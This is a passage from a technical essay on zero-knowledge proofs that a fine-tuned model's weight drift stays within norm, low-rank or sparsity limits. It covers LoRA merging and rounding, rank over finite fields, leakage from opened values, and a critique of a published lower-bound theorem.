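The verifier evaluates the polynomial at 0 and 1, gets 45 and 125, and confirms that they add up to 170. It then picks a random value for $X_1$, say 2, where the polynomial equals 245. In the second round the prover sends $49(1 + X_2)^2$, whose values at 0 and 1 are 49 and 196, which add up to 245. The verifier picks $X_2 = 3$ and gets 784. Finally, it checks that $\tilde\Delta(2, 3)^2$ is 784, which holds because $\tilde\Delta(2, 3)$ is 28. In a drift proof, $\tilde\Delta(2, 3)$ is the difference between the fine-tuned model's polynomial and the base model's at that point, and polynomial commitments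 can supply both values.

For the full matrix, a false total passes all 24 rounds with probability at most $48/q$, about $2^{-249}$ in a field of $2^{255}$ elements, so a cheating prover cannot realistically succeed by retrying. The protocol needs three additions to serve as a drift proof. The prover must mask the polynomials it sends, since in the example they would reveal a good deal about the drift. The total must stay hidden in a commitment, with a range proof that it is at most ε². The prover must also show that the entries are small enough to rule out wraparound. The projections with zeros in them are sufficient for this, however large their slack.

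Even an exact proof is exact only for the encoded weights. Fixed-point encoding rounds each weight of both models by up to half a step, so each entry of the drift can be off by up to one step, and the norm of a 4,096 by 4,096 drift can be off by up to 4,096 steps. With a scale of $2^{16}$, this worst-case error is 0.0625, more than the limit of 0.05 in the April version's experiments. A scale of $2^{32}$ reduces it to about one millionth, and the field is easily large enough for that scale.

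## How can a proof show that the change has low rank?

A rank limit, such as the rank-8 update that the firm promised the bank, is simpler to prove than a norm limit. The proof has no slack, so a drift of rank 9 is as certain to fail as one of rank 900. Shang and Chen's error bound for the proof is essentially correct. However, if a firm merges its adapter (LoRA's two thin matrices) into the base weights and rounds the result, the drift usually no longer has low rank. The protocol as written also gives the verifier a number it can use to test guesses about the secret weights.

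### From two thin matrices to one equation

For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, rank-8 LoRA trains a matrix $A$ with 8 columns and a matrix $B$ with 8 rows. The fine-tuned model computes with $W_0 + AB$, so the drift is $\Delta = AB$. Every row of $AB$ is a combination of the 8 rows of $B$, so at most 8 rows of the drift can be independent. Conversely, every matrix of rank 8 or less is a product of this kind. The prover can therefore prove the limit by showing that it knows an $A$ and $B$ of these sizes whose product is $\Delta$.

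Write $a_k$ for the columns of $A$ and $b_k$ for the rows of $B$. Let $f_k(X)$ be the polynomial whose coefficients are the entries of $a_k$, and $g_k(Y)$ the one whose coefficients are the entries of $b_k$. With the matrix encoding from the first section, $\Delta = AB$ becomes

$$P_{W^*}(X,Y) - P_{W_0}(X,Y) = \sum_{k=1}^{r} f_k(X)\,g_k(Y)$$

The protocol, which is the same in the April version and the revision with Yu, tests this equation at one point:

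1. The prover commits to $P_{W_0}$, $P_{W^*}$ and the $2r$ factor polynomials.
2. The verifier picks random field elements $x$ and $y$.
3. The prover reveals $P_{W_0}(x,y)$, $P_{W^*}(x,y)$ and all the values $f_k(x)$ and $g_k(y)$, with a proof that each is correct.
4. The verifier puts the values into the equation and accepts if the two sides agree.

The drift with rows (3, 6) and (5, 10) from the first section has the polynomial $3 + 6Y + 5X + 10XY$, which factors as $(3 + 5X)(1 + 2Y)$. At the point (2, 3), the polynomial equals 3 + 18 + 10 + 60 = 91, and the product of the factors is 13 × 7 = 91. Changing the 10 to 11 raises the rank to 2. The polynomial's value at (2, 3) becomes 97, and no single pair $f$, $g$ can match the new polynomial everywhere. A prover that knew the point in advance could still pass by committing to the constants $f = 97$ and $g = 1$, so it has to commit before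 the point is chosen.

The verifier must also be sure that each $f_k$ contains only $X$ and each $g_k$ only $Y$. If the software allowed both variables in $f_1$, the prover could submit the whole drift as $f_1$ and the number 1 as $g_1$, and a drift of any rank would pass.

### How often a false claim passes

Suppose the drift has rank above $r$. For any factor polynomials the prover commits to, the sum of their products is the polynomial of a matrix of rank at most $r$, so the two sides of the equation are different polynomials. For a 4,096 by 4,096 block, their difference has degree at most 8,190, as in the first section, so by the Schwartz–Zippel lemma they agree at a random point with probability at most $8{,}190/q$. In a field of $2^{256}$ elements, this is below $2^{-243}$, the figure in the revision. The revision's example field, the scalar field of the curve BLS12-381, has only about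 $2^{255}$ elements, so the bound there is about $2^{-242}$. Private retries defeat the 40-projection norm test, but they are useless here because the error probability is so small.

In the revision's tests, the prototype also rejected all 500 drifts of rank 16 under a limit of 8. This agrees with the theorem but adds little support, because zero failures in 500 trials would be unsurprising even if the true failure rate were 0.5%. Confidence in this proof therefore comes from the algebra.

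The prototype's prover finds the factors by singular value decomposition, which returns real numbers. The check is exact, so if the prover rounds those numbers to field elements, the factors will not multiply back to the encoded drift and even an honest proof will fail. A prover should instead use the adapter's own $A$ and $B$, or factor the encoded drift by Gaussian elimination modulo $q$.

Certificates for a rank limit are older than drift proofs. *Elimination-based certificates for triangular equivalence and rank profiles* (2019) describes one in which the verifier multiplies the matrix by a random vector and the prover must write the result as a combination of only $r$ columns. For the drift above and the vector (1, 1), the result is (9, 15), which is three times the first column. If the 10 were an 11, the result would be (9, 16), which is not a multiple of either column. In an earlier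 certificate, from *Essentially optimal interactive certificates in linear algebra* (2014), the matrix is scrambled at random and the prover must supply a nonzero vector that its top-left $(r+1) \times (r+1)$ block sends to zero. Both certificates need a verifier who can multiply by the matrix. The bank can't do that, but polynomial commitments remove the need.

The prover can also commit to $A$ and $B$ as two whole matrices and prove the product by sum-check. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses sum-check for matrix products in a system that proves every step of LoRA training. For a drift proof, the verifier would fix a random row point and a random column point. The remaining sum runs over the 8 columns of $A$, so sum-check needs only three rounds.

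### Merging and rounding

All of this assumes that the stored weights equal $W_0 + AB$ exactly. Even a small error can change the rank greatly, although it barely changes a norm. For example, the matrix with rows (0.3, 0.6) and (0.6, 1.2) has rank 1, because the second row is twice the first. Rounding its entries to whole numbers gives the rows (0, 1) and (1, 1), which have rank 2.

Rounding can raise a matrix's rank from 1 to the maximum for its size. *What You Will Gain By Rounding* (Neumann, Gemulla and Miettinen, 2016) studies the smallest rank that a real matrix can have if it rounds to a given matrix of zeros and ones. For the matrix with ones on and above the diagonal and zeros below it, the smallest rank is 1, although that matrix itself has full rank. For an example of the size used here, let the entry in row $i$ and column $j$ be $0.5 \times 1.0002^{\,j-i}$. This matrix has rank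 1, and for 4,096 rows and columns its entries lie between 0.22 and 1.14. Rounding, with halves going up, turns every entry below the diagonal into 0 and every other entry into 1, which raises the rank to 4,096.

This problem arises with real adapters when a firm merges them, which means adding $AB$ to the base weights and storing the sum in the base model's number format. The usual format, bfloat16, keeps 8 significant binary digits, so the gap between neighbouring values is 0.4% to 0.8% of the weight. Rounding therefore erases a change of less than about 0.2% to 0.4%.

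*Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks* (Sandha, Bansal and Sundararajan, 2026) measured the effect of rounding on a LoRA fine-tune of Nemotron-3.5, a 120-billion-parameter model from NVIDIA. The median update to a weight was 1.5% of one rounding step, and only 2.6% of the weights had an update of at least the half step needed to change their stored value. The adapter's full update had a norm of 0.123, but the change that reached the released weights had a norm of 0.042 and pointed in a quite different direction (cosine similarity of about 0.26). These figures imply a rounding error with a norm of about 0.12, nearly as large as the update.

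Whether a weight moves depends partly on its size in the base model, which is unrelated to the adapter's rows and columns. The remaining change is a scatter of single steps, about 436,000 of them in a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix at the average rate, and will normally have full or nearly full rank. An honest firm that merged a rank-8 adapter would therefore fail a rank-8 proof. Sandha and colleagues also propose a training method that accounts for the rounding. It makes the surviving part of the update useful but doesn't make it low-rank.

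### Keeping the adapter separate

The firm can avoid the problem by never merging the adapter into the base weights. It stores $A$ and $B$ beside the unchanged base weights and computes the two contributions separately for every input. If the firm commits to a matrix with 8 columns and a matrix with 8 rows, their product has rank at most 8, so no rank proof is necessary. The bank still needs evidence that the model it queries uses this hidden adapter, which requires a proof of inference.

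Many firms already serve adapters this way, and *EpiLoRA* (Tran and Yu, 2026) gives two reasons. Merging creates one full model per adapter, so the serving software can no longer process different customers' requests together. Merging into a low-precision base can also erase a small update. However, keeping the adapter separate slows responses. With the standard kernels of vLLM, a widely used serving program, one rank-64 adapter added 16% to the response time of an 8-billion-parameter model in bfloat16, and 43% when the base used a 4-bit format. Tran and Yu's software runs the adapter's arithmetic alongside the base model's and removes much of this delay.

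A certificate for the separate adapter does not apply to a merged copy, because the two can behave differently. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026) compares merged and unmerged versions of 51 fine-tuned checkpoints on 3,406 prompts. Under a rule fixed in advance, the two versions had to give the same answer on at least 99% of prompts and differ by at most 0.02 in three summary rates. Only 3 checkpoints met this rule. The policy should therefore state whether the firm serves the merged model or the separate adapter.

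### Storing the weights at higher precision

A firm that wants to merge the adapter can store the result in a more precise format, such as 32-bit floating point. This format has 24 significant binary digits, so its steps are 65,536 times smaller than bfloat16's, but it takes twice the memory. *Sol-H3* (2026), which is about speeding up a video-generation model, reports that merging into bfloat16 changed the model's predictions by 35% relative to keeping the adapter separate. Keeping the merged weights in 32 bits reduced the change to 6%.

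However, a 32-bit sum is still rounded, and the rank proof requires an exact sum, so the firm has to keep every digit. It can use fixed-point numbers, with a scale of $2^{16}$ for each of $A$ and $B$ and $2^{32}$ for the base weights, because multiplying $A$ by $B$ also multiplies their scales. If the base weights can be represented exactly at this scale, $W_0 + AB$ is a sum of whole numbers that needs no rounding, and the drift has rank exactly 8. If the firm later converts these weights to bfloat16 to serve them, the served model is no longer the one the proof covers.

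### Proving low rank plus a small error

The third approach is to accept the rounding and prove the weaker claim that $W^* = W_0 + AB + E$, where every entry of $E$ is at most half a rounding step. The tools for this already exist. *Certified but Private* (Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues, 2026) uses proofs of relations such as $A = BC + D$ between committed matrices, together with range proofs on individual entries. *Zero-Knowledge Model Checking* (2026) also combines proofs of committed matrix products with a range proof on every entry. A drift proof would need 16.8 million range checks per block, each with an interval that depends on the size of the weight.

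The room that this leaves is much larger than it sounds. Half a step in bfloat16 is between 1/512 and 1/256 of the weight, so the error matrix can have a norm of up to 1/512 to 1/256 of the norm of the weights. In the model of Sandha and colleagues the adapted weights have a norm of 1,354, which gives

$$\frac{1{,}354}{512} \approx 2.6 \quad\text{to}\quad \frac{1{,}354}{256} \approx 5.3$$

The whole adapter has a norm of 0.123, so the allowance for rounding error could contain an arbitrary full-rank change 21 to 43 times as large as the low-rank update itself. In the 32-bit format, the allowance is less than 0.1% of the adapter's norm, so the weaker claim is nearly as good as the exact one.

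If the proof lets the committed weights take any value, a firm can serve them at a higher precision than bfloat16 and use all of this room. The proof should also require every committed weight to be a valid bfloat16 number. This removes most of the room, since usually only one bfloat16 value lies within half a step of a given number.

Exact ties are the exception, and a dishonest firm can create many of them. Within each band between one power of two and the next, bfloat16 values are evenly spaced. The firm can use a rank-1 adapter that adds the same amount to every weight, and set that amount to half the spacing in one band. Nearly every weight in that band then lies exactly midway between two permitted values, and the firm can choose either one. If the weights are roughly normally distributed, the fullest band holds around 30% of them. In the running example, the firm could choose whether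 each of about 5 million weights stays the same or goes up by a full step, and still get a certificate for rank 1.

Leaving out one end of the interval prevents this. Liao and colleagues do this for rounding in their own system, where the permitted remainders run from $-\zeta/2$ to $\zeta/2 - 1$ for a step of $\zeta$, so each number has exactly one correct rounding. The merging software must then break ties the same way as the proof, but processors usually round a tie to the even neighbour. With one end of the interval left out, the claim becomes that the weights are the correct rounding of the base plus a rank-8 update. The stored drift can still have full rank, but the 65,536 numbers in $A$ and $B$ determine all its entries. This is the policy to ask for if a firm insists on merging into bfloat16.

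### Rank modulo a prime

The random-point check measures the rank of the encoded drift in the finite field, where a number counts as zero if it is a multiple of $q$. This rank is never higher than the ordinary one, but it can be lower. With the toy prime $q = 10{,}007$, consider the drift

$$\begin{pmatrix} 100 & 1 \\ -7 & 100 \end{pmatrix}$$

When $q$ = 10,007, the proof would accept a drift matrix with rows (100, 1) and (−7, 100) as rank 1, although its rank over the integers is 2. Its determinant is 10,000 + 7 = 10,007, which is zero modulo $q$. Modulo $q$, the second row is 100 times the first, because 100 × 100 = 10,000, which equals −7. Neither version of Shang and Chen's paper distinguishes rank over the integers from rank modulo $q$.

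A bound on determinants shows when the difference matters. If a drift has rank above $r$ over the integers, some square piece of it with $r+1$ rows and columns has a nonzero determinant, called a minor. The field can miss this only if the minor is a multiple of $q$, and so at least $q$ in size. By Hadamard's inequality, an $n$ by $n$ determinant with entries no larger than $M$ is at most $(M\sqrt{n})^n$. Suppose every entry of the drift is below $2^{17}$, which is enough for the difference between two 16-bit integers. At rank 8 the minors have 9 rows, so they are at most

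$$\left(2^{17} \times 3\right)^9 \approx 2^{167}$$

This is far below a $q$ of $2^{255}$, so no nonzero minor can become zero modulo $q$, and the drift meets the limit under both ranks or under neither.

The same argument works up to rank 12. At rank 16 the bound is about $2^{324}$ and the guarantee is gone. The failure is not just theoretical, since lattice-reduction algorithms can construct a 17 by 17 matrix with entries of about 16 bits and a determinant of exactly $q$. But the prover gains little. If a drift has rank $r$ in the field and a higher rank $R$ over the integers, some nonzero minor with $R$ rows must be divisible by $q^{R-r}$, so

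$$q^{R-r} \le \left(M\sqrt{R}\right)^R$$

For 17-bit entries and a $q$ of about $2^{255}$, this gives the following limits:

| Rank in the field | Highest possible rank over the integers |
|---|---|
| 8 | 8 |
| 12 | 12 |
| 16 | 17 |
| 32 | 34 |
| 64 | 69 |

An auditor who allows rank 64 will rarely object to rank 69, but does need a proof that the entries are small, which the published rank protocol lacks. Without that proof, a drift of rank 1 in the field can have full rank over the integers, with entries nearly as large as $q$. The projections with zeros from the last section can supply this proof, but the limit on the entries has to fit the encoding. If the drift carries a scale of $2^{32}$ and its entries have 32 bits, the guarantee is exact only up to rank 6, and a rank limit of 8 could let through a drift of rank 9.

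For LoRA, a neater solution is to put range proofs on the entries of $A$ and $B$ instead of the entries of the drift. If these are all below $2^{24}$, no entry of $AB$ exceeds $8 \times 2^{48} = 2^{51}$, so the product never wraps around. The drift then equals $AB$ over the ordinary integers, has rank at most 8, and has no enormous entries. This takes 65,536 range checks, 256 times fewer than checking the drift itself, and works at any practical rank.

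### What the opened values reveal

In step 3 of the protocol, the prover reveals $P_{W^*}(x,y)$ and $P_{W_0}(x,y)$. The verifier can subtract them to get $P_\Delta(x,y)$, a single number that depends on every entry of the secret drift. Two different drifts give the same number with a probability of about $2^{-242}$, so the number serves as a fingerprint of the drift.

Suppose the bank suspects that the firm is selling a free adapter from a public website. The bank computes that adapter's product $AB$, evaluates the polynomial at the same $(x,y)$, and compares the result with the opened value. A match confirms the suspicion. If the opened value is zero, the firm is serving the base model unchanged. The fresh random number in a commitment is meant to prevent such guessing, but opening the values removes that protection. If the firm has multiplied the public adapter by an unknown factor, the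 bank can find the factor by dividing the opened value by the public adapter's value.

Repeated live checks can reveal an adapter that the firm trained on private data, though guessing will not, if the firm answers them with the same committed factor polynomials. Each $f_k$ and $g_k$ has 4,096 coefficients, so its values at 4,096 different points determine it. In the small example, two checks are enough, because if $f(2) = 13$ and $f(3) = 18$, then $f$ must be $3 + 5X$. For every check, a firm could choose a new pair $A$, $B$ with the same product, but this would change only the separate values of $f_k$ and $g_k$, not the fingerprint.

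The April version argues that the protocol is zero-knowledge because the commitments are hiding and the opening proofs reveal nothing. But a hiding commitment does not conceal values that the prover opens on purpose. Liao and colleagues define hiding as revealing nothing about the polynomial "beyond opened evaluations", and *Info-Commit* (2020) notes that a standard polynomial commitment hides only the values at unqueried points.

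The revision's argument is longer but has the same gap. A proof of zero knowledge must describe a simulator, a procedure that produces convincing transcripts without the secret. The revision's simulator picks random factor polynomials and opens values that fit them. Anyone who knows the true drift can evaluate it at the point in the transcript. The result matches the opened value in a real proof but almost never in a simulated one, so the two are easy to tell apart and the protocol as written is not zero-knowledge.

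### Keeping the values committed

The repair is to prove the same equation without revealing any secret value in it. After the verifier has picked $(x,y)$, the prover commits to the numbers $v = P_{W^*}(x,y)$, $s_k = f_k(x)$, $t_k = g_k(y)$ and $p_k = s_k t_k$, each with fresh randomness. It then proves three things in zero knowledge:

1. The committed $v$, $s_k$ and $t_k$ are the correct values of the committed polynomials at $x$ and $y$.
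2. Each $p_k$ is the product of $s_k$ and $t_k$.
3. The number $v - P_{W_0}(x,y) - (p_1 + \dots + p_r)$ is zero.

Proofs for the product of two hidden numbers are standard, and *Practically Efficient Secure Computation of Rank-based Statistics Over Distributed Datasets* (2023) lists one among its basic tools. For the last item, the commitments should be additively homomorphic, like those in RoFL. The verifier combines them into a commitment to the whole expression, and the prover proves that the committed value is zero. If the base model is public, the verifier computes $P_{W_0}(x,y)$ itself.

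At rank 8, the repair adds only eight product proofs and a few dozen short commitments, and the random-point check stays as strong as before. The verifier now sees only commitments and zero-knowledge proofs, so it has no fingerprint to compare with a guess. A firm could also use an existing proof for matrix arithmetic, such as the one in Zhong and colleagues' system, which opens only masked versions of the secret matrices. Their relation $A = BC + D$ is the LoRA equation if $A$ is the fine-tuned weights, $B$ and $C$ are the adapter's two thin matrices, and $D$ is the base weights.

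## How can a proof show that only a few weights changed?

A policy can also freeze whole layers, or let the firm change only a few weights. Proving that a layer is frozen takes almost no computation. The sparse proof that Shang and Chen published in April 2026 works only if the prover adds a check that the paper doesn't list. The proof also processes a mark for every weight in the block, even if only 100 weights changed. A method from a different proof system lists the changes instead, which takes far less computation. An honest firm can still fail either proof, because saving a model in a new number format can alter nearly every weight.

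### Frozen layers

A frozen layer has zero drift, but its two commitments look unrelated if the firm used a fresh random number for the fine-tuned model. One common kind of commitment makes the comparison easy. Setty, Thaler and Wahby, in *Unlocking the Lookup Singularity with Lasso*, describe commitments built from public group elements $g_1, \dots, g_n$, called generators. The prover raises each generator to the power of one committed number and multiplies the results. A further generator $h$, raised to the random number $\rho$, hides the weights:

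$$C = h^{\rho} \prod_i g_i^{W_i}$$

The verifier divides the fine-tuned commitment by the base commitment:

$$\frac{C^*}{C_0} = h^{\rho^* - \rho_0} \prod_i g_i^{\Delta_i}$$

If no weight changed, every factor except the first equals 1, and the quotient is $h^x$ with $x = \rho^* - \rho_0$. The prover then uses Schnorr's protocol to show that it knows $x$. It sends $h^a$ for a random $a$, receives a random challenge $c$, and answers with $s = a + cx$. The verifier checks that $h^s$ equals $h^a$ times the quotient to the power $c$. The proof takes under 100 bytes on common curves, regardless of the layer's size. A prover that passed this check with an altered layer would know two openings of $C^*$, one to its own weights and one to the base weights, which the commitment's binding property makes infeasible.

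The bank may not need even this proof. If the base is public and the policy freezes a layer, the bank already knows every weight in it. The firm can reuse the base's commitment for that layer, and the bank compares two short values. The proof is useful when the commitments already exist, for example because the firm made them before agreeing to the policy.

Hash-based commitments don't allow this division. The April prototype uses them for vectors, so with that prototype the firm should reuse the base's commitment too. The random-point check also works with any polynomial commitment, as long as the prover keeps the value hidden.

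### Marking the changed weights

Now suppose that the firm may change at most $k = 100$ of the $n = 2^{24}$ weights in the running example, and wants to hide which ones. The core of Shang and Chen's proof in the April version is as follows:

1. The prover commits to $W^*$, to a declared drift $\Delta'$, and to a marking vector $u$ with a 1 for each changed weight and a 0 for every other.
2. It proves that the marks add up to at most $k$.
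3. It proves that $\Delta'$ is zero wherever the mark is 0.
4. The verifier picks a vector $r$ of $n$ random field elements, and the prover shows that $\langle r, W^* \rangle - \langle r, W_0 \rangle = \langle r, \Delta' \rangle$.

The last step catches changes that the prover left out of $\Delta'$. Let $e = \Delta - \Delta'$ be the undeclared part, and suppose that its entry $e_j$ is not zero. The check passes only if $\langle r, e \rangle = 0$, which means

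$$r_j e_j = -\sum_{i \ne j} r_i e_i$$

Whatever the other random numbers are, exactly one value of $r_j$ satisfies this equation, so the check misses the change with probability $1/q$. With the toy prime 10,007, a firm that hid changes of 4 and 3 would pass only if $4r_1 + 3r_2$ were a multiple of 10,007. For each $r_2$, only one of the 10,007 possible values of $r_1$ satisfies this. In a field of $2^{255}$ elements, the firm would have practically no chance of passing by retrying in private. The proof also has no slack or wraparound problems, because it only tests whether two encoded weights are the same field element.

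The experiments in the April version include an attack that flips 1% of a model's weights. The results include a miss rate below $10^{-10}$ for changes beyond the limit. That figure must have come from the theory, because an experiment would need about 30 billion trials to support it, which would take more than eight years at the paper's 9 milliseconds per verification.

The protocol also has a gap that tests would miss unless the testers deliberately tried dishonest marks. The paper describes the marks as binary but doesn't list a proof that each one is 0 or 1. Without one, a firm could change every weight in the matrix and mark half of them with 1 and the other half with −1. The marks would add up to zero, and every listed check would pass. The April version mentions "range and zero tests" when describing its software, so the prototype may enforce the rule, but the protocol has to state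 it. The April version's step-by-step protocol also omits the proof that the right-hand side in step 4 really is $\langle r, \Delta' \rangle$, although an earlier list in the same paper includes it. A prover who could put any number there could always pass the check.

A simpler design avoids both problems. The declared drift isn't needed, because the commitments to $W^*$ and $W_0$ already fix the real one. The prover has to show that the marks add up to at most $k$ and that, for every position $i$,

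$$u_i^2 - u_i = 0 \quad\text{and}\quad (1 - u_i)\,\Delta_i = 0$$

The first equation forces each mark to be 0 or 1, and the second forces the drift to be zero wherever the mark is 0. *The Spartan zkSNARK framework* explains how to test millions of such equations together. The verifier gives each equation a random coefficient, and the prover uses sum-check to show that the resulting weighted sum is zero. For this block, a false claim passes with probability about $2^{-248}$.

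### What still grows with the model

The marking vector has one entry per weight, so declaring 100 changes in a block of 16.8 million weights takes 16.8 million marks. Committing to them takes little computation with the commitments described above, because a mark of 0 contributes a factor of 1 and a mark of 1 takes a single multiplication. But Setty and colleagues point out that the prover's other work grows with the number of entries, even if they are all 0 or 1.

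The random vector $r$ is a bigger problem. It has a 32-byte field element for each 2-byte weight, so it takes up 537 MB, 16 times as much as the matrix. The April prototype avoids sending the vector by sending a short seed from which the verifier generates it. But expanding the seed still takes the verifier 16.8 million steps, while the paper's theorem puts the verifier's time at a few steps per change, with only a logarithmic dependence on $n$.

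The verifier can fix this with a structured vector $r$, built from 24 random numbers $x_1, \dots, x_{24}$, one for each binary digit of a position. Each entry of $r$ is the product of 24 factors, where factor $b$ is $x_b$ if digit $b$ of the entry's position is 1 and $1 - x_b$ if it is 0. Then $\langle r, \Delta \rangle$ is the value at $x$ of the 24-variable polynomial $\tilde\Delta$ from the exact norm proof, and a polynomial commitment can supply it. The chance of a miss rises from $1/q$ to $24/q$, which is still about $2^{-250}$.

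### Listing the changes

A prover can avoid the marks altogether by committing to a list of changes. Setty, in *Spartan*, developed this idea for a different purpose, namely committing to the large and mostly empty matrices that describe a computation. For a drift proof, the list has $k$ pairs, each with a position $p_j$, written as 24 binary digits, and a value $v_j$. A firm with fewer than $k$ changes fills up the list with zero values, which also hides the exact number. The prover commits to $W^*$ and the list, the verifier picks a random point $x$, and the prover shows in zero knowledge that

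$$\tilde W^*(x) - \tilde W_0(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{k} v_j \prod_{b=1}^{24} \big(p_{j,b}\, x_b + (1 - p_{j,b})(1 - x_b)\big)$$

The product equals 1 when $x = p_j$ and 0 at every other position, so the right-hand side is the polynomial of the drift on the list.

Drift C from the first section changes only the bottom-right entry of a two-by-two matrix, by 50. Its list contains one pair, position (1, 1) and value 50, and its polynomial is $50X_1X_2$, which equals 300 at the point (2, 3). If the firm also raised the top-left entry by 1 and left this change off the list, the true polynomial would gain the term $(1 - X_1)(1 - X_2)$ and would equal 302 at the same point.

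The right-hand side is always the polynomial of a drift with at most $k$ nonzero entries, whatever list the prover commits to, because pairs with the same position add together. If the real drift has more than $k$ nonzero entries, the two polynomials differ, so they agree at a random point with probability at most $24/q$.

Once $x$ is known, each pair takes 24 multiplications, so 100 pairs take 2,400. The prover also has to show that each of the 2,400 digits is 0 or 1. Setty's construction includes this check, which is as important here as it is for the marks. Without it, a prover could set every digit of a position to 1/2, which is a valid field element. Each factor in the product would then be 1/2 whatever $x$ is, and that single pair would add the same amount to all 16.8 million weights.

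A sparsity limit alone does not limit the size of the changes. A list of the changes also makes it easy to limit their size, because the exact norm proof has to add up only 100 squares instead of 16.8 million.

For longer lists, Setty removes the 24 multiplications per pair with a method called Spark, which splits each position into a row and a column. After the verifier picks $x$, the prover computes one table with the row part of the product for all 4,096 rows and another with the column part for all 4,096 columns. Each pair then needs only one lookup in each table. To prove that the lookups are correct, the prover keeps a counter for each table entry. Every lookup reads the entry with its current counter and writes it back with the counter raised by 1. If all lookups are correct, the starting table plus everything written contains the same items as the final table plus everything read.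 The verifier checks this by comparing two products at random points.

Spark's tables and counters add a fixed overhead, so it improves on the plain list only when many weights change. By a count of the values in Setty's scheme, the prover commits to about 8,900 numbers for 100 changes, compared with 2,500 for the plain list. If 1% of the weights changed, Spark would need about 1.2 million numbers, compared with 4.2 million for the plain list.

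Setty assumed that an honest party commits to the list and the counters, because in that setting the verifier does it. In a drift proof, the firm commits to them, and it may cheat. Setty and colleagues later proved that Spark is secure even then, without modification. The firm would still have to build some of the software. According to its documentation on Docs.rs, spartan2 0.3.0, a library based on Setty's work, does not implement Spark, and its proofs are not zero-knowledge.

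Part of the prover's work still grows with the size of the block. To prove the value of $\tilde W^*(x)$, the prover has to process all 16.8 million weights, because ordinary polynomial commitments take time proportional to the total number of entries, even if most are zero.

### Rows, channels and named layers

A policy has to specify whether its limit counts single weights or whole rows. Soft prompts teach a model a few new input vectors, which Shang and Chen treat as changed rows in the embedding matrix, which holds one vector per token. In the April version, they recommend a limit equal to the number of prompt tokens times the length of a vector. For 20 tokens and vectors of length 4,096, that is 81,920 weights. But a firm could use the same allowance to change two weights in every row of a 32,000-token vocabulary. Elsewhere in that version, they set the limit to the number of changed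 rows, although their definition of sparse drift counts single weights. Under that definition, a limit of 20 would not cover one new row, which has 4,096 weights.

A row limit also takes less computation to prove than the equivalent limit on single weights. After the prover has committed to $W^*$, the verifier picks a random point for the column variables, which turns each row of the drift into one number. An unchanged row always gives 0, and a changed row gives 0 with probability at most $12/q$. The prover then uses a list of row positions to show that at most 20 of these numbers are nonzero. With 15 digits per position, this takes 300 multiplications, compared with about 2.2 million for a list of 81,920 single weights. The same method works for image models, with each output channel (the group of weights that produces one feature map) treated as a row.

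If the policy names the layers that may change, the firm needs only frozen-layer proofs for the others. The April version instead suggests setting $k$ to the total number of weights in the chosen layers. Since its sparse proof treats the whole model as one vector, a firm could then change that many weights in any layers it liked.

### Making the positions public

A firm willing to reveal which weights changed can use a much simpler proof. When it divides the two commitments, only $h$ and the generators of the changed weights remain in the quotient. The firm then uses the same protocol as for a frozen layer to prove that it knows the exponents of these 101 generators. The proof is about 3.3 KB, and neither side has to process the other 16.8 million weights.

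The bank learns the positions of the changed weights but not their new values. How much the positions reveal depends on which block of weights changed. Changed rows in an embedding matrix show which words the firm worked on, and that could be a trade secret. A competitor would learn little from the name of a retrained layer.

### Rounding and re-quantising

Suppose the base file uses 32-bit numbers, and the firm edits 100 weights and saves its copy in bfloat16, which drops the last 16 binary digits of each weight. A weight stays the same only if those digits were already zero. If the digits are effectively random, about one weight in 65,536 stays the same, or about 256 in the whole matrix. The April version advises adding "a small margin for numerical effects" to some sparsity limits, but no small margin would cover a change to nearly every weight.

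Saving the file this way also changes layers that the firm never trained, so a frozen-layer proof would fail for them.

Quantised formats add another difficulty because they store each weight as a small whole number, to be multiplied by a scale that many weights share. For example, the largest weight in a row might be 1.27, stored as 127 with a scale of 0.01. If the firm raises that weight to 1.28 and quantises the row again, the scale becomes about 0.01008. A weight stored as 50 is still stored as 50, but it now stands for 0.504 instead of 0.5, and every other nonzero weight in the row changes too.

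The two sides can avoid this problem by agreeing on the base in the format that the firm will serve. If the format rounds each weight separately, the bank can round the public base the same way and use the rounded copy as $W_0$, so that the served model differs from $W_0$ only by the 100 edits. If weights share a scale, the two sides should take the quantised model as the base, and the firm should edit its stored numbers directly and leave the scales unchanged. If the firm has to recompute the scales, only a limit on the number of changed rows is realistic.

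## Are short proofs possible only for restricted kinds of change?

Suppose the bank lets the firm change up to 10% of the weights, or about 1.7 million in the running example, anywhere in the matrix and by any amount. Both versions of Shang and Chen's paper contain a theorem that seems to rule out a short proof for such a loose policy, and Shang and Chen conclude from it that short proofs need restricted drift classes. The argument for the theorem fails, and even a correct version would not apply to the kind of proof the paper builds. Short proofs exist for every drift class that a computer can check efficiently, and restricting the class mainly saves the prover work.

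### The theorem and its argument

The theorem applies to policies that limit only the number of changed weights, where the limit $t$ is a fixed share of all $n$ weights (below one quarter in the revision with Yu). This is the sparse class from the last section with a very large $k$. Under these policies, non-interactive proofs that are statistically sound, meaning they are secure even against a prover with unlimited computing power, must have length at least a constant times $n$.

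The argument comes from communication complexity, the study of how many bits two people must exchange to compute something about data they hold separately. Alice has a list $x$ and Bob has a list $y$, each with $n$ entries. The Hamming distance between the lists is the number of positions where they differ. Bob wants to know whether the distance is at most $t$ or at least $3t$, and either answer is acceptable if the distance lies in between. Only Alice may send a message.

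In the revision, Alice treats $x$ as the base weights, runs the prover and sends the proof to Bob, who treats $y$ as the fine-tuned weights and runs the verifier. The verifier accepts if the distance is at most $t$, because the proof system is complete, and rejects if it is at least $3t$, because the system is sound. The proof therefore serves as Alice's message. The revision cites a result that every message for this problem needs on the order of $n$ bits, so the proof must be that long too.

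### A few hundred bits are enough

The cited result is about a much harder problem. When $t$ is 10% of $n$, Alice can send Bob 100 of her weights, at positions they pick using shared random numbers. Bob counts how many differ from his own and accepts if there are fewer than 20. He wrongly rejects a distance of $t$ with probability 0.2% and wrongly accepts a distance of $3t$ with probability 0.9%. At 16 bits per weight, the message is 1,600 bits long, regardless of the model's size.

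Sampling needs more positions when $t$ is a smaller share of $n$, but Huang, Shi and colleagues, in *The Communication Complexity of the Hamming Distance Problem*, describe a sketch for lists of bits whose length doesn't depend on $t$ at all. Shared random numbers put each position into a subset with probability $1/(2t)$. Alice sends one bit, which records whether her list has an odd or an even number of ones in the subset, and Bob compares it with the same bit for his list. If the lists differ in $k$ positions, the two bits differ with probability

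$$\frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{2}\left(1 - \frac{1}{t}\right)^k$$

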